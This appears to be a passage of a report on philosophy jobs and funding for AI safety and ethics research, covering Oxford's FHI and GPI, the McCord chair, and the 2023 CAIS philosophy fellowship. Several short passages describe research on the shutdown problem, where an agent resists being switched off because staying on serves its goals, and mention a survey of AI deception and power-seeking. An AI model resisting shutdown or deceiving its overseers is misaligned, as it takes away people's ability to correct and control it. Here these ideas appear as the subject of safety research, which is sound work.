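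Two other job titles, neither of which mentions safety, contain clues to who is paying. PhilJobs' *Senior faculty positions* included a "Canada Research Chair (Tier 1) in Critical AI Studies and Ethics" from 17 November. Canada Research Chairs are a federal program, so public money funds this post. The title "Dalal Family Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Ethics" suggests that a private gift funds a fixed-term job.

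Bowdoin College, in Maine, has advertised for an *Assistant Professor of Philosophy (AI)* two years in a row. The first advertisement was for a tenure-track post starting in July 2026, and the second gives a start date of July 2027. The college did not explain why it advertised again. It may have failed to fill the first post, lost the person it chose, or decided to hire a second person, though a second AI hire seems the least likely at a small college. If the first search failed, the college either found no suitable candidate or lost its preferred candidates to other jobs. Losing them to other jobs is quite plausible, since so many departments are hiring in the same field.

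In the first year, Bowdoin preferred people who studied AI through either applied ethics or the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. In the second year, it stated a preference only for mind and cognitive science, though it still filed the job under applied ethics too.

Competition may also explain why some departments started hiring early, since an early deadline can let a department make an offer before its rivals do. Michigan's deadline was 13 October 2025, and PhilJobs noted that this was outside the calendar recommended by the American Philosophical Association, which sets the earliest deadline at 1 November. The University of South Carolina began reviewing applications on 20 October.

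Tenure-track jobs tend to pay more than postdocs and last longer. San José State University expected to pay an assistant professor in its philosophy department between $86,000 and $90,000 from August 2026, at least $24,000 more than the minimum salary for the Illinois postdoc.

### Postdocs who teach ethics to computer scientists

Some of the fixed-term jobs exist because computer science students need ethics teaching. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, philosophers design and teach short ethics modules within ordinary computer science courses.

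For 2025–26, Harvard University offered one or more fellowships of up to three years in its philosophy department. Fellows spend half their time on their own research and half on the program, which includes teaching and mentoring. The first appointments were "pending funding and program needs", and the second and third years depend on the same conditions and a satisfactory review. Harvard did not identify the source of the funding.

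Stanford University has a similar program and planned to hire three or four fellows for 2026–27. They also divide their time equally between the program and their own research, and they write assignments, teach modules and train teaching assistants for computer science courses. The fellows belong to Stanford's ethics center and its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Applicants could have a doctorate in philosophy, law, political science or several other fields. They had to be able to teach ethics but did not have to specialize in it, and Stanford gave priority to people with a background in computer science.

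That priority makes these posts more relevant to safety than their titles suggest. Much safety research is technical, so philosophers can contribute more easily if they can read machine learning papers. Teaching alongside computer scientists for a year or more would help them learn to do that.

A fellow's research can be close to safety even when the job is in ethics. Stanford University appointed Milan Mossé, a moral and political philosopher with a doctorate from Berkeley and a master's degree in computer science. He planned to design tests of whether language models that screen resumes discriminate, a typical subject in AI ethics. He was also working on the right to an explanation, meaning what people are owed when an automated system makes a decision about them. Stanford describes this work as providing a normative foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens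 inside a model. Safety researchers use interpretability to look for deception, as in the King's College London postdoc, so this part of his research could interest them even though he came to it through questions of justice.

Stanford's fellowships are also easy to miss in a keyword count. On 2 November 2026, PhilJobs listed a "Postdoctoral Fellow" job with "Priority to candidates with CS background" in the specialization field. It is probably a new round of the Stanford program, given the similar wording. The listing does not mention AI, so it is not among the 44 counted, although it may represent three or four jobs.

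When the funder of a teaching or ethics postdoc can be identified, it is usually the university. At the University of Cincinnati, the college supports the *Postdoctoral Fellow in AI Ethics, College of Arts and Sciences* through a scheme called the A&S Action Collaborative. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign expected its postdoc to contribute to a forum on human flourishing in a digital age. It also tied renewal to student enrollments, which a funder that cared mainly about research would have little reason to do.

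Universities will still need ethics modules after each fellow leaves, so these programs could last for decades while hiring philosophers only on temporary contracts. A safety researcher could build a reputation in one of them and still have to move after two or three years.

### Toronto and artificial consciousness

Other postdocs are mainly for research. One of the European jobs in the November listings is a three-year post in the philosophy of AI, the philosophy of climate science or the general philosophy of science. Another is in the philosophy of AI, "broadly understood".

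The University of Toronto advertised a more specific post in October 2026, a fixed-term research fellowship in its Artificial Consciousness Initiative, with applications due by 8 January 2027. Candidates could specialize in the philosophy of AI, philosophy of mind, ethics, or decision theory (the study of rational choice). The PhilJobs entry lists no funder.

This is one of the closest of the 44 listings to AI welfare. It includes ethics and decision theory, which suggests that the initiative is also interested in practical questions, such as how people should treat a system when they cannot tell whether it is conscious. That is an inference from a list of specializations, and a project on consciousness could instead be purely about the theory of mind.

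The tenure-track job for a consciousness specialist, listed the same autumn, covers some of the same topics and could last an entire career. But its holder could work on the human brain instead and never write about AI.

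## Oxford: two institutes that closed and a donor's chair

Employers seldom name a funder in job advertisements, but some foundations publish their grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reported grants totalling about $38 million to two research institutes in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in April 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which closed in July 2025. Between the two closures, the faculty gained an endowed chair in philosophy and AI from a donor with very different views about the dangers of AI.

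### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 and ran it until it closed 19 years later. Ough calls it one of the "quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world" in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Its researchers, who included the philosopher Toby Ord, studied what could destroy humanity or permanently spoil its future, and contributed to early work on AI alignment and governance. Much of this was AI safety in the narrow sense, although FHI also had people working on pandemics. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made him famous in the technology industry, and Elon Musk gave FHI £1 million in 2015 for research on the threat from AI, according to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*.

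In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave FHI about $2 million in general support. It explained at the time that money not tied to a project would let FHI offer someone a job without waiting for a grant decision, and promise to keep paying researchers between grants. A post at Oxford did not guarantee that a philosopher at FHI would have funding for the next year's salary. FHI's other funders then included the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, and several individuals.

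A much larger award, worth up to £13,428,434 over three years, followed in July 2018. It paid for many temporary places but no permanent ones. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the biggest parts were for a training program and for hiring and keeping researchers in biosecurity and AI governance. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* adds that the money would cover a Research Scholars Programme for early-career researchers until 2021 and full funding for up to eight graduate students.

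Open Philanthropy committed $12,250,810 of this award, roughly 70 percent of the maximum at the exchange rate it had used for an Oxford grant that February. The rest depended on successful hiring. But the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported in its closing statement that in 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. Open Philanthropy last updated the award in January 2021, so FHI probably never received the remainder.

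Some money continued to arrive. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI totalling about $20.4 million, including a 2021 grant of $3.1 million over two years for the research scholars. That grant went through the university, so the university must have made an exception to the freeze or agreed to the grant beforehand. Open Philanthropy also gave $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that supported effective altruism projects, rather than through the university.

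In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In a statement quoted by 404 Media (*Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*), FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Anders Sandberg, a former senior research fellow, wrote of "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in his final report, which the Oxford Times quoted. Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). He resigned from the university after the closure.

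These accounts come from people who had lost their institute, and Sandberg (2024) warns in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Daily Nous reported in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* that the faculty had not made its reasons public. The article listed personnel problems, administrative problems, changed funding priorities and dislike of the research as possible reasons, without favoring any.

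None of the explanations from FHI's side involves a shortage of money. Its largest funder had promised more if FHI could hire, but the faculty would not let it. FHI's employer lost interest before its funder did, although people considering a grant-funded post usually worry about the funder.

### Four-year fellowships at the Global Priorities Institute

*Research positions at the Oxford University Global Priorities Institute* (Australasian Association of Philosophy, 2020) shows that GPI was recruiting philosophers for four-year fellowships in October 2020, when FHI, in the same faculty, could not hire. Open Philanthropy funded both institutes, and both had close ties to effective altruism. The faculty therefore had no general rule against this sort of money or philosopher. Something particular to FHI, such as its management, its staff or some of its research, more likely caused the freeze.

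GPI opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good with limited resources. It employed philosophers, economists and psychologists, and its philosophers worked mostly on ethics and decision theory. Open Philanthropy supported it with six grants totaling about $17.6 million.

| Awarded | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | £2,410,953 ($3,112,969) | 5 years | General support, including three early-career researchers |
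| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | Not stated | General support, for more early-career fellows |
| June 2021 | £2,391,333 ($3,333,997) | 4 years | General support |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 ($2,296,001) | 2 years | General support |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 ($2,506,291) | Not stated | Operating costs |
| October 2023 | £2,395,000 ($3,078,461) | Not stated | Operating costs |

GPI planned from the beginning to hire for temporary posts. It intended to use the 2018 money to hire "early-career" and "non-tenured" people, according to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute*, and Open Philanthropy used the same two words about the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy made its 2021 grant as part of its work to increase the number of people researching humanity's long-run future. By 2022, it was classifying its support for GPI as work on global catastrophic risks.

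The fellowships were attractive. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Vacancies*, fellows had no required teaching and had to spend at least half of their time on the institute's research agenda, which they helped to set. A new PhD in a visiting job might instead teach several courses a term and write at weekends.

GPI advertised at least seven fixed-term philosophy fellowships that started between 2021 and 2023. PhilJobs' *Senior Research Fellows in Philosophy* offered two from September 2021, and PhilJobs' *Post Doctoral Research Fellow* offered three from September 2022, with salaries of £33,309 to £40,927. A year later GPI advertised for another postdoc, at £34,308 to £42,155 (PhilJobs' *Postdoctoral Research Fellow in Philosophy*), and another senior fellow, at £50,300 to £58,284 (PhilJobs' *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy*). Even the senior fellow would have earned about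 £10,000 less than the minimum the LSE offered an assistant professor two years later.

### How much of GPI's philosophy concerned AI

When it closed, the Global Priorities Institute published a list of about 100 philosophy papers by its staff and by outsiders who had contributed to its working paper series. Thirteen are on risks from AI, and another nine are on "digital minds", a category that includes AI welfare. The largest group, about 40 papers, is on longtermism, extinction and the ethics of population size.

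Every paper in the two AI categories that has a date is from 2023 or later, so GPI's philosophers took up AI fairly late, after the institute had hired most of them for other specialties. General support, which Open Philanthropy provided, lets researchers change direction like this without asking for a new grant, but it also means the funder can't be sure in advance how much AI work it is paying for.

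Some of the work was very close to technical safety research. Elliott Thornley wrote several papers on the shutdown problem, the difficulty of designing a capable AI agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to cause its own shutdown. Staying on usually helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would prefer some outcomes to others when both take the same length of time, but it would have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, and so no reason to give anything up to change when it shuts down. He and four co-authors later tried to train simple agents to behave this way, in a paper for a technical AI safety conference in 2025.

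Other fellows criticized the case for worrying about AI. David Thorstad wrote *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* and *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which disputes the idea that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. He also argued in *Ethics*, a leading journal, that some calculations of the value of preventing extinction contain mistakes. Thorstad thought the reasons for Open Philanthropy's heavy spending on AI safety were weak, but it made four more grants to GPI after 2020, the year of his first paper there. Most of his critical papers are dated 2024, when GPI still relied on Open Philanthropy's money. This is decent evidence that Open Philanthropy didn't require the researchers it funded to agree with it, at least at GPI.

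### The closure of GPI

GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason on its closing page. The dates suggest its grants were running out. Open Philanthropy awarded it a four-year grant in June 2021, which would have ended in June 2025 if it started when it was awarded. The most recent of the six grants on Open Philanthropy's list dates from October 2023. The first of the four-year fellows from GPI's 2020 round would have started around September 2021, so they were also about to finish.

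Open Philanthropy may have decided not to renew its support, but it may equally have stopped giving because GPI or the faculty had already decided to close the institute. The route of the money also changed in the last years. Good Ventures recorded the February 2023 grant as going through Effective Ventures Foundation, and two payments that October, one through that charity and one through the university. The change could reflect trouble with the faculty or simply a cheaper way to pay for events and office staff.

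A fellow who joined GPI in September 2023 had 23 months there before it closed, regardless of who made that decision.

### Where the philosophers went

GPI's first two directors both had university jobs that didn't depend on its grants. Hilary Greaves had the safest position. She directed GPI from 2017 to 2022 and was also a professor of philosophy at Oxford (Global Priorities Institute, *Our team*), and she is still at the university. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, took leave from the University of Toronto to run GPI and kept some teaching there (Vivalt, *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*).

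Andreas Mogensen moved the other way. University of Oxford's *Andreas Mogensen* lists him as an associate professor in the faculty from 2015 to 2021 and a senior research fellow at GPI from 2019. Oxford normally makes its associate professors permanent after a review, so he appears to have given up a secure teaching post for a research post that relied on grants. He is now an Associate Professorial Research Fellow at the LSE, a title that again indicates a research job.

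Some of the others found faculty posts. Thorstad left for a tenure-track job at Vanderbilt University before GPI closed. Christian Tarsney, who later benefited from a grant in Texas, is now at the University of Toronto Scarborough. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, went to Forethought, a nonprofit research group that relies on donations. Some former Oxford philosophers now work for AI companies.

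These people are the easiest to trace, because academics appear on university websites and conference programs, so they may not be typical of everyone who left. GPI named eleven universities where alumni of its economics training program had gone, including Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, but it published no list for its philosophers. FHI said only that its former staff would continue their research at Oxford and elsewhere, and that AI companies, governments and nonprofits had taken up its subjects.

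A GPI fellowship could lead to a lasting job for a philosopher with a good publication record, but other universities created those jobs. Oxford kept Greaves, who already had a professorship. Neither the faculty's records nor the funder's mention any additional permanent post at Oxford in GPI's field that came from the $17.6 million.

### The group in London

The LSE's Global Priorities Research Group, which advertised two postdocs on PhilJobs in autumn 2026, is GPI's successor in most respects, though not legally. Mogensen leads it. The group takes its name from GPI's field and aims to study how to identify, rank and address the world's most pressing problems. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* repeats GPI's rule that postdocs must spend at least half their time on an agenda that they help to set.

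The group's first workshop is planned for 16 and 17 December 2026. PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists eight speakers, and at least six, including Greaves and Tarsney, wrote or co-wrote papers on GPI's list. The topics include transformative AI and how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds.

The LSE describes the group as "newly established" and houses it in its Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science. The group is also narrower than GPI was. The LSE's announcement described a program of philosophical research on how people and institutions should allocate resources, whereas GPI also employed economists and psychologists.

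Each of the two postdocs lasts four years, ideally starting in September 2027, so the posts would end in 2031. The PhilJobs listing is dated 16 October 2026. Salaries start at £43,277, so the two posts will cost at least £346,000 in basic pay, before pensions, annual raises and overheads.

The LSE does not name the funder in its advertisement. It says that "funding is available" for four years for each post, which suggests an outside award, since a department paying from its own budget would have less reason to mention funding. Coefficient Giving is the obvious candidate because, under its earlier name, it funded GPI, but another foundation or a private donor could also be funding the group.

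AI safety is an optional part of the work. The LSE calls the ability to research large-scale risks and opportunities from transformative AI "desirable but not essential", so a specialist in population ethics could get one of the posts and never write about AI. Judging by GPI, though, many people who start in population ethics end up writing about AI.

### The McCord chair and the Human-Centered AI Lab

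In September 2024, five months after FHI closed, a new nonprofit called the Cosmos Institute announced that it would support an AI lab in the same faculty. SiliconANGLE's *AI nonprofit Cosmos Institute launches new research initiatives, venture arm* (2024) lists Brendan McCord and Jack Clark among the institute's founding fellows. McCord, a former technologist at the US Defense Department, chairs the institute, and Clark co-founded Anthropic. The lab came with a chair, the McCord Professorship of Philosophy and AI.

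Philipp Koralus, who studies human reasoning, became the first McCord Professor and the head of the Human-Centered AI Lab. In the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, McCord refers to "the endowment" of the professorship but only to "founding support" for the lab. The chair should therefore last indefinitely, but the lab will eventually need more money. Oxford did not state the size of either gift.

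Koralus was already teaching philosophy at Oxford, so the chair gave the faculty an extra philosopher only if the university filled his old post. He was also a founding fellow of the Cosmos Institute, so he had unusually close links to the donor. His successors may have none. A donor who endows a chair can influence its subject but cannot expect to agree with everyone who later holds it.

The lab aims to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software and AI systems. It starts from the ideas of reason, decentralization and human autonomy. In its launch essay, the Cosmos Institute worries that AI could become an "autocomplete for life", so convenient that people stop thinking and deciding for themselves. A lab project might therefore try to build a system that helps users examine a question instead of giving them an answer.

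This is some distance from AI safety in the narrow sense. The Cosmos Institute rejects both "existential pessimism", which it associates with calls to pause AI development, and the enthusiasm of those who want to develop technology as fast as possible. It also warns that new forms of governance, some prompted by fears about AI safety, can erode freedom. Several readers objected on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about extinction from AI. One complained that McCord had treated the issue as a choice between emotional attitudes instead of answering the arguments that AI could kill everyone. McCord had written earlier that he sympathized with the concern about catastrophe but did not want to focus only on it.

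Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of safety could still include research on how to stop AI from weakening people's judgment, because that research aims to reduce a harm. The chair is in "philosophy and AI", so a later McCord Professor could work on the shutdown problem, but the title alone does not make the chair a safety post.

The lab also hosts Cosmos fellows, who may spend between a term and a year there or at another institution. The first four included machine learning and software engineers from Apple and LinkedIn and a research scientist at a quantum computing firm. Several had studied both philosophy and computer science, but the fellowships suit engineers with philosophical interests better than they suit philosophers who need a job.

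### The Institute for Ethics in AI

The lab is part of the Institute for Ethics in AI, which also belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy. Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, funded the institute through a £150 million gift to Oxford in 2019. The gift was also for a large new humanities building, the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre, so the total is a poor guide to the amount available for salaries.

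The institute has created regular faculty posts as well as research fellowships. Carissa Véliz, for example, is an associate professor there and a tutorial fellow at Hertford College, and she writes mainly about privacy and the ethics of prediction. Joint posts like hers include teaching undergraduates. Colleges need tutors every year, whatever happens to a particular line of research, so the university has a strong reason to keep these posts.

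Most of this is AI ethics, not safety in the narrow sense. By the end of July 2025, the faculty had lost the two institutes closest to AI safety, both of which relied on grants, and kept the Institute for Ethics in AI, which a very large gift had helped to build. The type of funding is part of the explanation, but the faculty had also chosen to make that institute part of its teaching and permanent staff, which it did not do for FHI.

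### The cost of a permanent post

Some illustrative figures show why the philosophers at FHI and GPI had fixed-term contracts. Suppose that a philosopher costs a university £100,000 a year, including pension contributions and overheads. Suppose also that the university spends 4 percent of an endowment each year and leaves the rest invested. The capital needed is then:

£100,000 ÷ 0.04 = £2,500,000

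A three-year postdoc at the same yearly rate costs £300,000. A foundation could fund eight of these for the price of one endowed post and have £100,000 left over.

The post may need more capital, because salaries rise. If the investments return 6 percent a year and the university spends 4 percent, the fund grows by 2 percent. If the cost of the professor grows by 3 percent a year, the fund's income will cover only about 78 percent of the post after 25 years. To keep up, the university could spend no more than 3 percent a year, so it would need about £3.3 million at the start.

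GPI's first grant, £2,410,953 from Open Philanthropy in 2018, was nearly the price of one permanent post in this example. It let GPI plan to hire three researchers for a new institute and support its other work for five years. All six grants totalled roughly £14 million, which at 4 percent would have paid for five or six philosophers indefinitely. But Open Philanthropy would have had to give the whole sum at the outset, before it knew whether GPI's research was good.

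Grantmakers have other reasons to prefer postdocs. If a postdoc's work disappoints, the funder can decline to pay for another postdoc, but it can't normally take back an endowment. Funding postdocs also lets a foundation move its money when a new problem becomes urgent.

In the first three years, £2.5 million buys three years of work from an endowed professor or about 25 from postdocs. The professor would need about 25 years to do as many years of work. This delay matters especially in AI safety, because a funder who believes the most dangerous period will come within ten years gets far more research in that period from postdocs, and the income the endowment would produce in 2060 is worth little to them.

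The calculation leaves out what a permanent philosopher does besides research. A professor can supervise doctoral students for decades, teach undergraduates who have never heard of AI safety, and sit on hiring committees. Eight postdocs whose contracts end together can do hardly any of this, and some will take their experience out of the field because they can't find another job in it. A funder that wants AI safety to become an ordinary part of philosophy therefore has reason to pay for at least a few permanent posts, even at eight times the price.

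Money alone does not create a permanent post. The university must agree to employ the person after the donor has lost interest, appoint a successor in the same subject, and make up the difference if the investments do badly. It must also find students who want the courses. So a department may turn down a chair in a subject it doesn't want to teach, however generous the donor.

A postdoc requires much less from a university, but still needs an employer, an office and a faculty willing to run the search. FHI had a funder ready to pay for more researchers and lacked only a faculty willing to run the search. A foundation can guard against this by making a university's commitment a condition of the grant. It could, for example, pay a new lecturer's salary for the first five years if the department promises to take it over in the sixth. At £100,000 a year, that would cost £500,000, a fifth of the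 cost of the endowment, and the department would have to decide before the search began whether it wanted the post permanently.

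## The Center for AI Safety's 2023 philosophy fellowship

Twelve philosophers worked on AI safety at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco for seven months in 2023. Unlike the philosophers at GPI, they all had to work on the subject, but they didn't need previous experience in it.

### The offer

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, founded the Center, which had about fourteen employees and collaborators according to its *About Us* page. In *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022) invited doctoral students and people with doctorates to spend January to August 2023 working on conceptual problems in the field. The Center had advertised the fellowship's eight places on PhilJobs two weeks earlier and encouraged professors to apply.

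The pay was high for a junior philosopher. Besides the $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing, the Center offered travel, daily lunch and dinner, and students' university fees. The grant and housing money together came to about $2,700 a week from 9 January to 4 August, a rate of about $140,000 a year. The Illinois postdoc paid at least $62,000 a year, although rents are much lower in Urbana than in San Francisco.

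Applicants sent a writing sample and a personal statement by 7 October 2022. The Center interviewed some of them remotely and planned to fly the selected candidates to San Francisco for a weekend starting 18 November. The fellowship's dates suited academics fairly well because a professor would miss one term of teaching, and a new PhD could finish just before the next academic year.

The Center's main argument for hiring philosophers was that AI safety was a young field with vague concepts. Computer scientists who want to measure whether a model seeks power, for instance, first have to decide what counts as power. The Center thought philosophers were good at this kind of work and pointed to Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers, who had already helped develop the field. It also invited applicants to look for flaws in existing arguments about existential risk, so skeptics could apply.

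The Center offered full-time research work after the fellowship to the fellows who did best. It also named six organizations that had expressed interest in philosophers with safety experience, though one of them, FHI, was still under its hiring freeze.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 13 guest speakers. Nine were philosophers or ethicists, including Railton and Hilary Greaves, and four, including two from DeepMind, worked in machine learning.

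### The collapse of FTX

In the 2023 discussion on Daily Nous, Patrick Lin wrote that he thought the Center relied mainly on the FTX Future Fund and asked whether it was still solvent. The fund's money came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The fund had planned to distribute $100 million in 2022, and AI safety was one of its areas of interest (Beckstead 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund*). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Lin wrote that the fund had to cancel most of its grants, and he linked to a Reuters report about academics who had lost money and feared having to repay what they had already received.

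William D'Alessandro, one of the fellows, replied that Open Philanthropy "came forward to fund the fellowship after the FTX collapse". Open Philanthropy's records support the second half of this account. In February 2023 it awarded $1,433,000 for the fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety*. The same grant covered prizes for competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, a large machine learning meeting that had ended two months earlier, as one would expect if the funder was replacing lost money. Open Philanthropy had also given the Center other support in November 2022, the month FTX failed.

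D'Alessandro's reply and the dates make it fairly safe to infer that the Future Fund was originally going to pay the fellows, but neither grant record mentions FTX.

FTX went bankrupt a week before the visiting weekend and two months before the fellowship began, when some candidates had probably already arranged leave or passed up other work. If no other donor had stepped in, they could have lost seven months' pay at short notice. The rescue also made the fellowship dependent on the largest funder of FHI and GPI, so three of the main places where philosophers worked on AI risk now relied heavily on the same donor.

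### The cost of each fellow

The grant record does not give a cost per fellow, because the money also paid for the prizes and for a workshop on adversarial robustness, which is how well an AI system withstands inputs designed to make it fail. But the figures set limits. Twelve fellows at the advertised $80,000 come to $960,000:

$1,433,000 − $960,000 = $473,000

The remaining $473,000 had to cover the workshop and the prizes, and presumably also travel, food, student fees and staff time. Open Philanthropy spent at most about $119,000 per fellow, which is the whole grant divided by twelve, and at least $80,000 if the grant covered all the stipends. The Center may have added its own money, so the full cost could be higher.

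### Papers, workshops and a special issue

The Center for AI Safety credits the fellows with 18 papers on its fellowship page and 21 in *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, and in 2026 it claimed more than 25. The rise is plausible, since philosophers often take years to publish a paper. News items on the fellowship page from February to October 2023 name 13 papers, of which nine were drafts and four were journal articles. Fellows wrote one of the drafts, a survey of deception by AI systems, with members of the Center's staff.

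Halfway through, the fellows posted drafts on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, under the title *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. They wanted comments from the people whose arguments they were examining.

Some of the papers applied existing moral theories to AI. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argued for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts no matter how much good they would do. If a system concludes that mass murder would produce the best outcome, Barrington thinks it is much more likely to be badly misaligned than correct, and an absolute constraint would guard against the disaster in either case. D'Alessandro wrote about possible risks from a related approach, in which AI systems follow standard forms of deontology, the family of moral theories that judges acts by duties and rules as well as by their results.

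Others examined the case for expecting AI systems to be dangerous. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all seek the same useful things, such as power. In his second month, Elliott Thornley drafted *There are No Coherence Theorems*, in which he argued against the claim, common among safety researchers, that mathematics shows any sufficiently capable agent will act as if maximizing a single measure of value. He later worked on the shutdown problem at GPI.

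Some of the fellows' work fell outside AI safety in the narrow sense. Four fellows co-wrote a paper arguing that language models cannot replace human participants in research. Robert Long studied whether AI systems could be sentient, and Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini published *A Case for AI Wellbeing* on Daily Nous in July 2023. Open Philanthropy had classified the grant under risks from advanced AI, but the grant also paid for research on AI welfare.

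At least one collaboration continued after the fellowship. In July 2023, Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini co-wrote a newspaper article about AI's present and future harms, and two years later they published their broad definition of AI safety.

The fellows also tried to interest other philosophers in AI safety. They received $50,000 to run a workshop for technical and conceptual researchers. They also started three workshops at philosophy conferences and two books, one of which Oxford University Press has agreed to publish. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited a special issue on AI safety for *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, and received more than 30 submissions.

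The special issue is probably the best evidence that the fellowship reached people other than its twelve fellows, who are unlikely to have written most of the 30 papers. A philosopher who needs publications to get a job or tenure takes a risk by writing on a subject that few good journals want, and a special issue reduces that risk. Some contributors may have submitted papers they had already written, so the issue doesn't show that they were new to the subject.

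### Where the fellows worked before and after

The Center advertised eight places but took twelve fellows. Four of the twelve already had faculty jobs, Gallow was a senior research fellow at a university institute, and the other seven were doctoral students, recent graduates or postdocs.

In the table, "permanent" includes tenure-track posts, and "fixed-term" includes doctoral study. Many online profiles give only a job title, so some contract types are inferences. Most profiles are also undated, so a fixed-term post in the last column may have ended by late 2026.

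| Fellow | Faculty job before? | Before | After | Latest post listed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Goldstein | Yes | Associate professor, Australian Catholic University (permanent) | Associate professor, University of Hong Kong (permanent) | Same (permanent) |
| Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | Yes | Assistant professor, Rutgers–Newark (permanent) | Same (permanent) | Same (permanent) |
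| Nick Laskowski | Yes | Assistant professor, probably at Maryland (permanent) | Assistant professor, Maryland (permanent) | Same (permanent) |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | Yes | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong (permanent) | Same (permanent) | Same (permanent) |
| Dmitri Gallow | Research post | Senior research fellow, Australian Catholic University (type unclear) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
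| William D'Alessandro | No | Postdoc, Munich (fixed-term) | Postdoc, Oxford (fixed-term) | Same (fixed-term) |
| Elliott Thornley | No | Recent doctorate, Oxford (fixed-term) | Postdoc, GPI, Oxford (fixed-term) | Postdoc, MIT (fixed-term) |
| Frank Hong | No | Recent doctorate, University of Southern California (fixed-term) | Postdoc, University of Hong Kong (fixed-term) | Same (fixed-term) |
| Robert Long | No | Recent doctorate, New York University; FHI researcher (fixed-term) | Sought donations for his salary (fixed-term) | Co-founder, Eleos AI (no end date given) |
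| Jacqueline Harding | No | Doctoral student, Stanford (fixed-term) | Same (fixed-term) | Same, due to finish in 2026 (fixed-term) |
| Mitchell Barrington | No | Doctoral student, Michigan (fixed-term) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Harry Lloyd | No | Doctoral student, Yale (fixed-term) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

All four professors had faculty jobs after the fellowship, and only Goldstein had moved to another university. None of the seven junior fellows has a confirmed tenure-track post. This is not necessarily a poor result, because three of them had not finished their doctorates in 2023, and the average wait between finishing a doctorate and getting a first tenure-track job was more than a year in Zhao's data.

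For some of the junior fellows, the fellowship was one in a series of temporary jobs. D'Alessandro finished his doctorate in 2017, was a postdoc in Munich from 2020, and went from the Center to another postdoc, according to the University of Oxford. A European Marie Curie scheme and UK Research and Innovation supported that post, so he moved from philanthropic to public funding.

Open Philanthropy's money supported Thornley for longer, because he went on to GPI in 2023, according to the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley*. The Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley* lists him as a postdoctoral associate at MIT and describes the shutdown problem as his main focus so far. He has therefore kept the same subject through at least two changes of employer.

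Hong's present position is less certain. The University of Hong Kong's AI&Humanity Lab lists him as a postdoc, but his profile there also places him "currently" at the Center for AI Safety, so the profile is probably out of date. The university has advertised similar two-year posts with a possible third year. A postdoc who started on those terms in 2023 would have finished by the end of 2026.

As soon as the fellowship ended, Long looked for private money on Manifund, a website where donors pay for individual projects. He asked for a salary so that he could study AI consciousness instead of spending time on job applications, funding applications and journalism. He later co-founded Eleos AI and discussed AI welfare with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice.

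Faculty jobs are not always secure either. Goldstein and Gallow were both at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy at Australian Catholic University, which MINT Lab's *J. Dimitri Gallow* calls "the late Dianoia Institute". Goldstein may have moved to Hong Kong because the institute closed rather than because of the fellowship, although his new work on AI safety may have helped him get the job.

None of the later posts in the table is at the Center, despite its offer of full-time work for the best fellows. GPI is the only one of the six outside organizations in the Center's advertisement that appears in the table as a later employer.

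### What the fellowship changed

Several fellows changed subject around 2023. Goldstein wrote his dissertation on the meaning of sentences and worked on philosophical logic before he turned to AI, according to Forethought's *Simon Goldstein*. He now studies AI rights, AI welfare and the threat AI may pose to humanity. D'Alessandro had published on mathematical proof, and Thornley mostly on population ethics. Thornley's first AI paper on the Center's list appeared six weeks after the fellowship began.

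Other fellows were already interested in AI, and the fellowship gave them more time to work on it. Long had led a group on digital minds at FHI. Kirk-Giannini became interested in emerging technologies as a graduate student, according to Rutgers University, and had already moved part of his research to AI and ethics. Both would probably have kept writing about AI without the Center's support.

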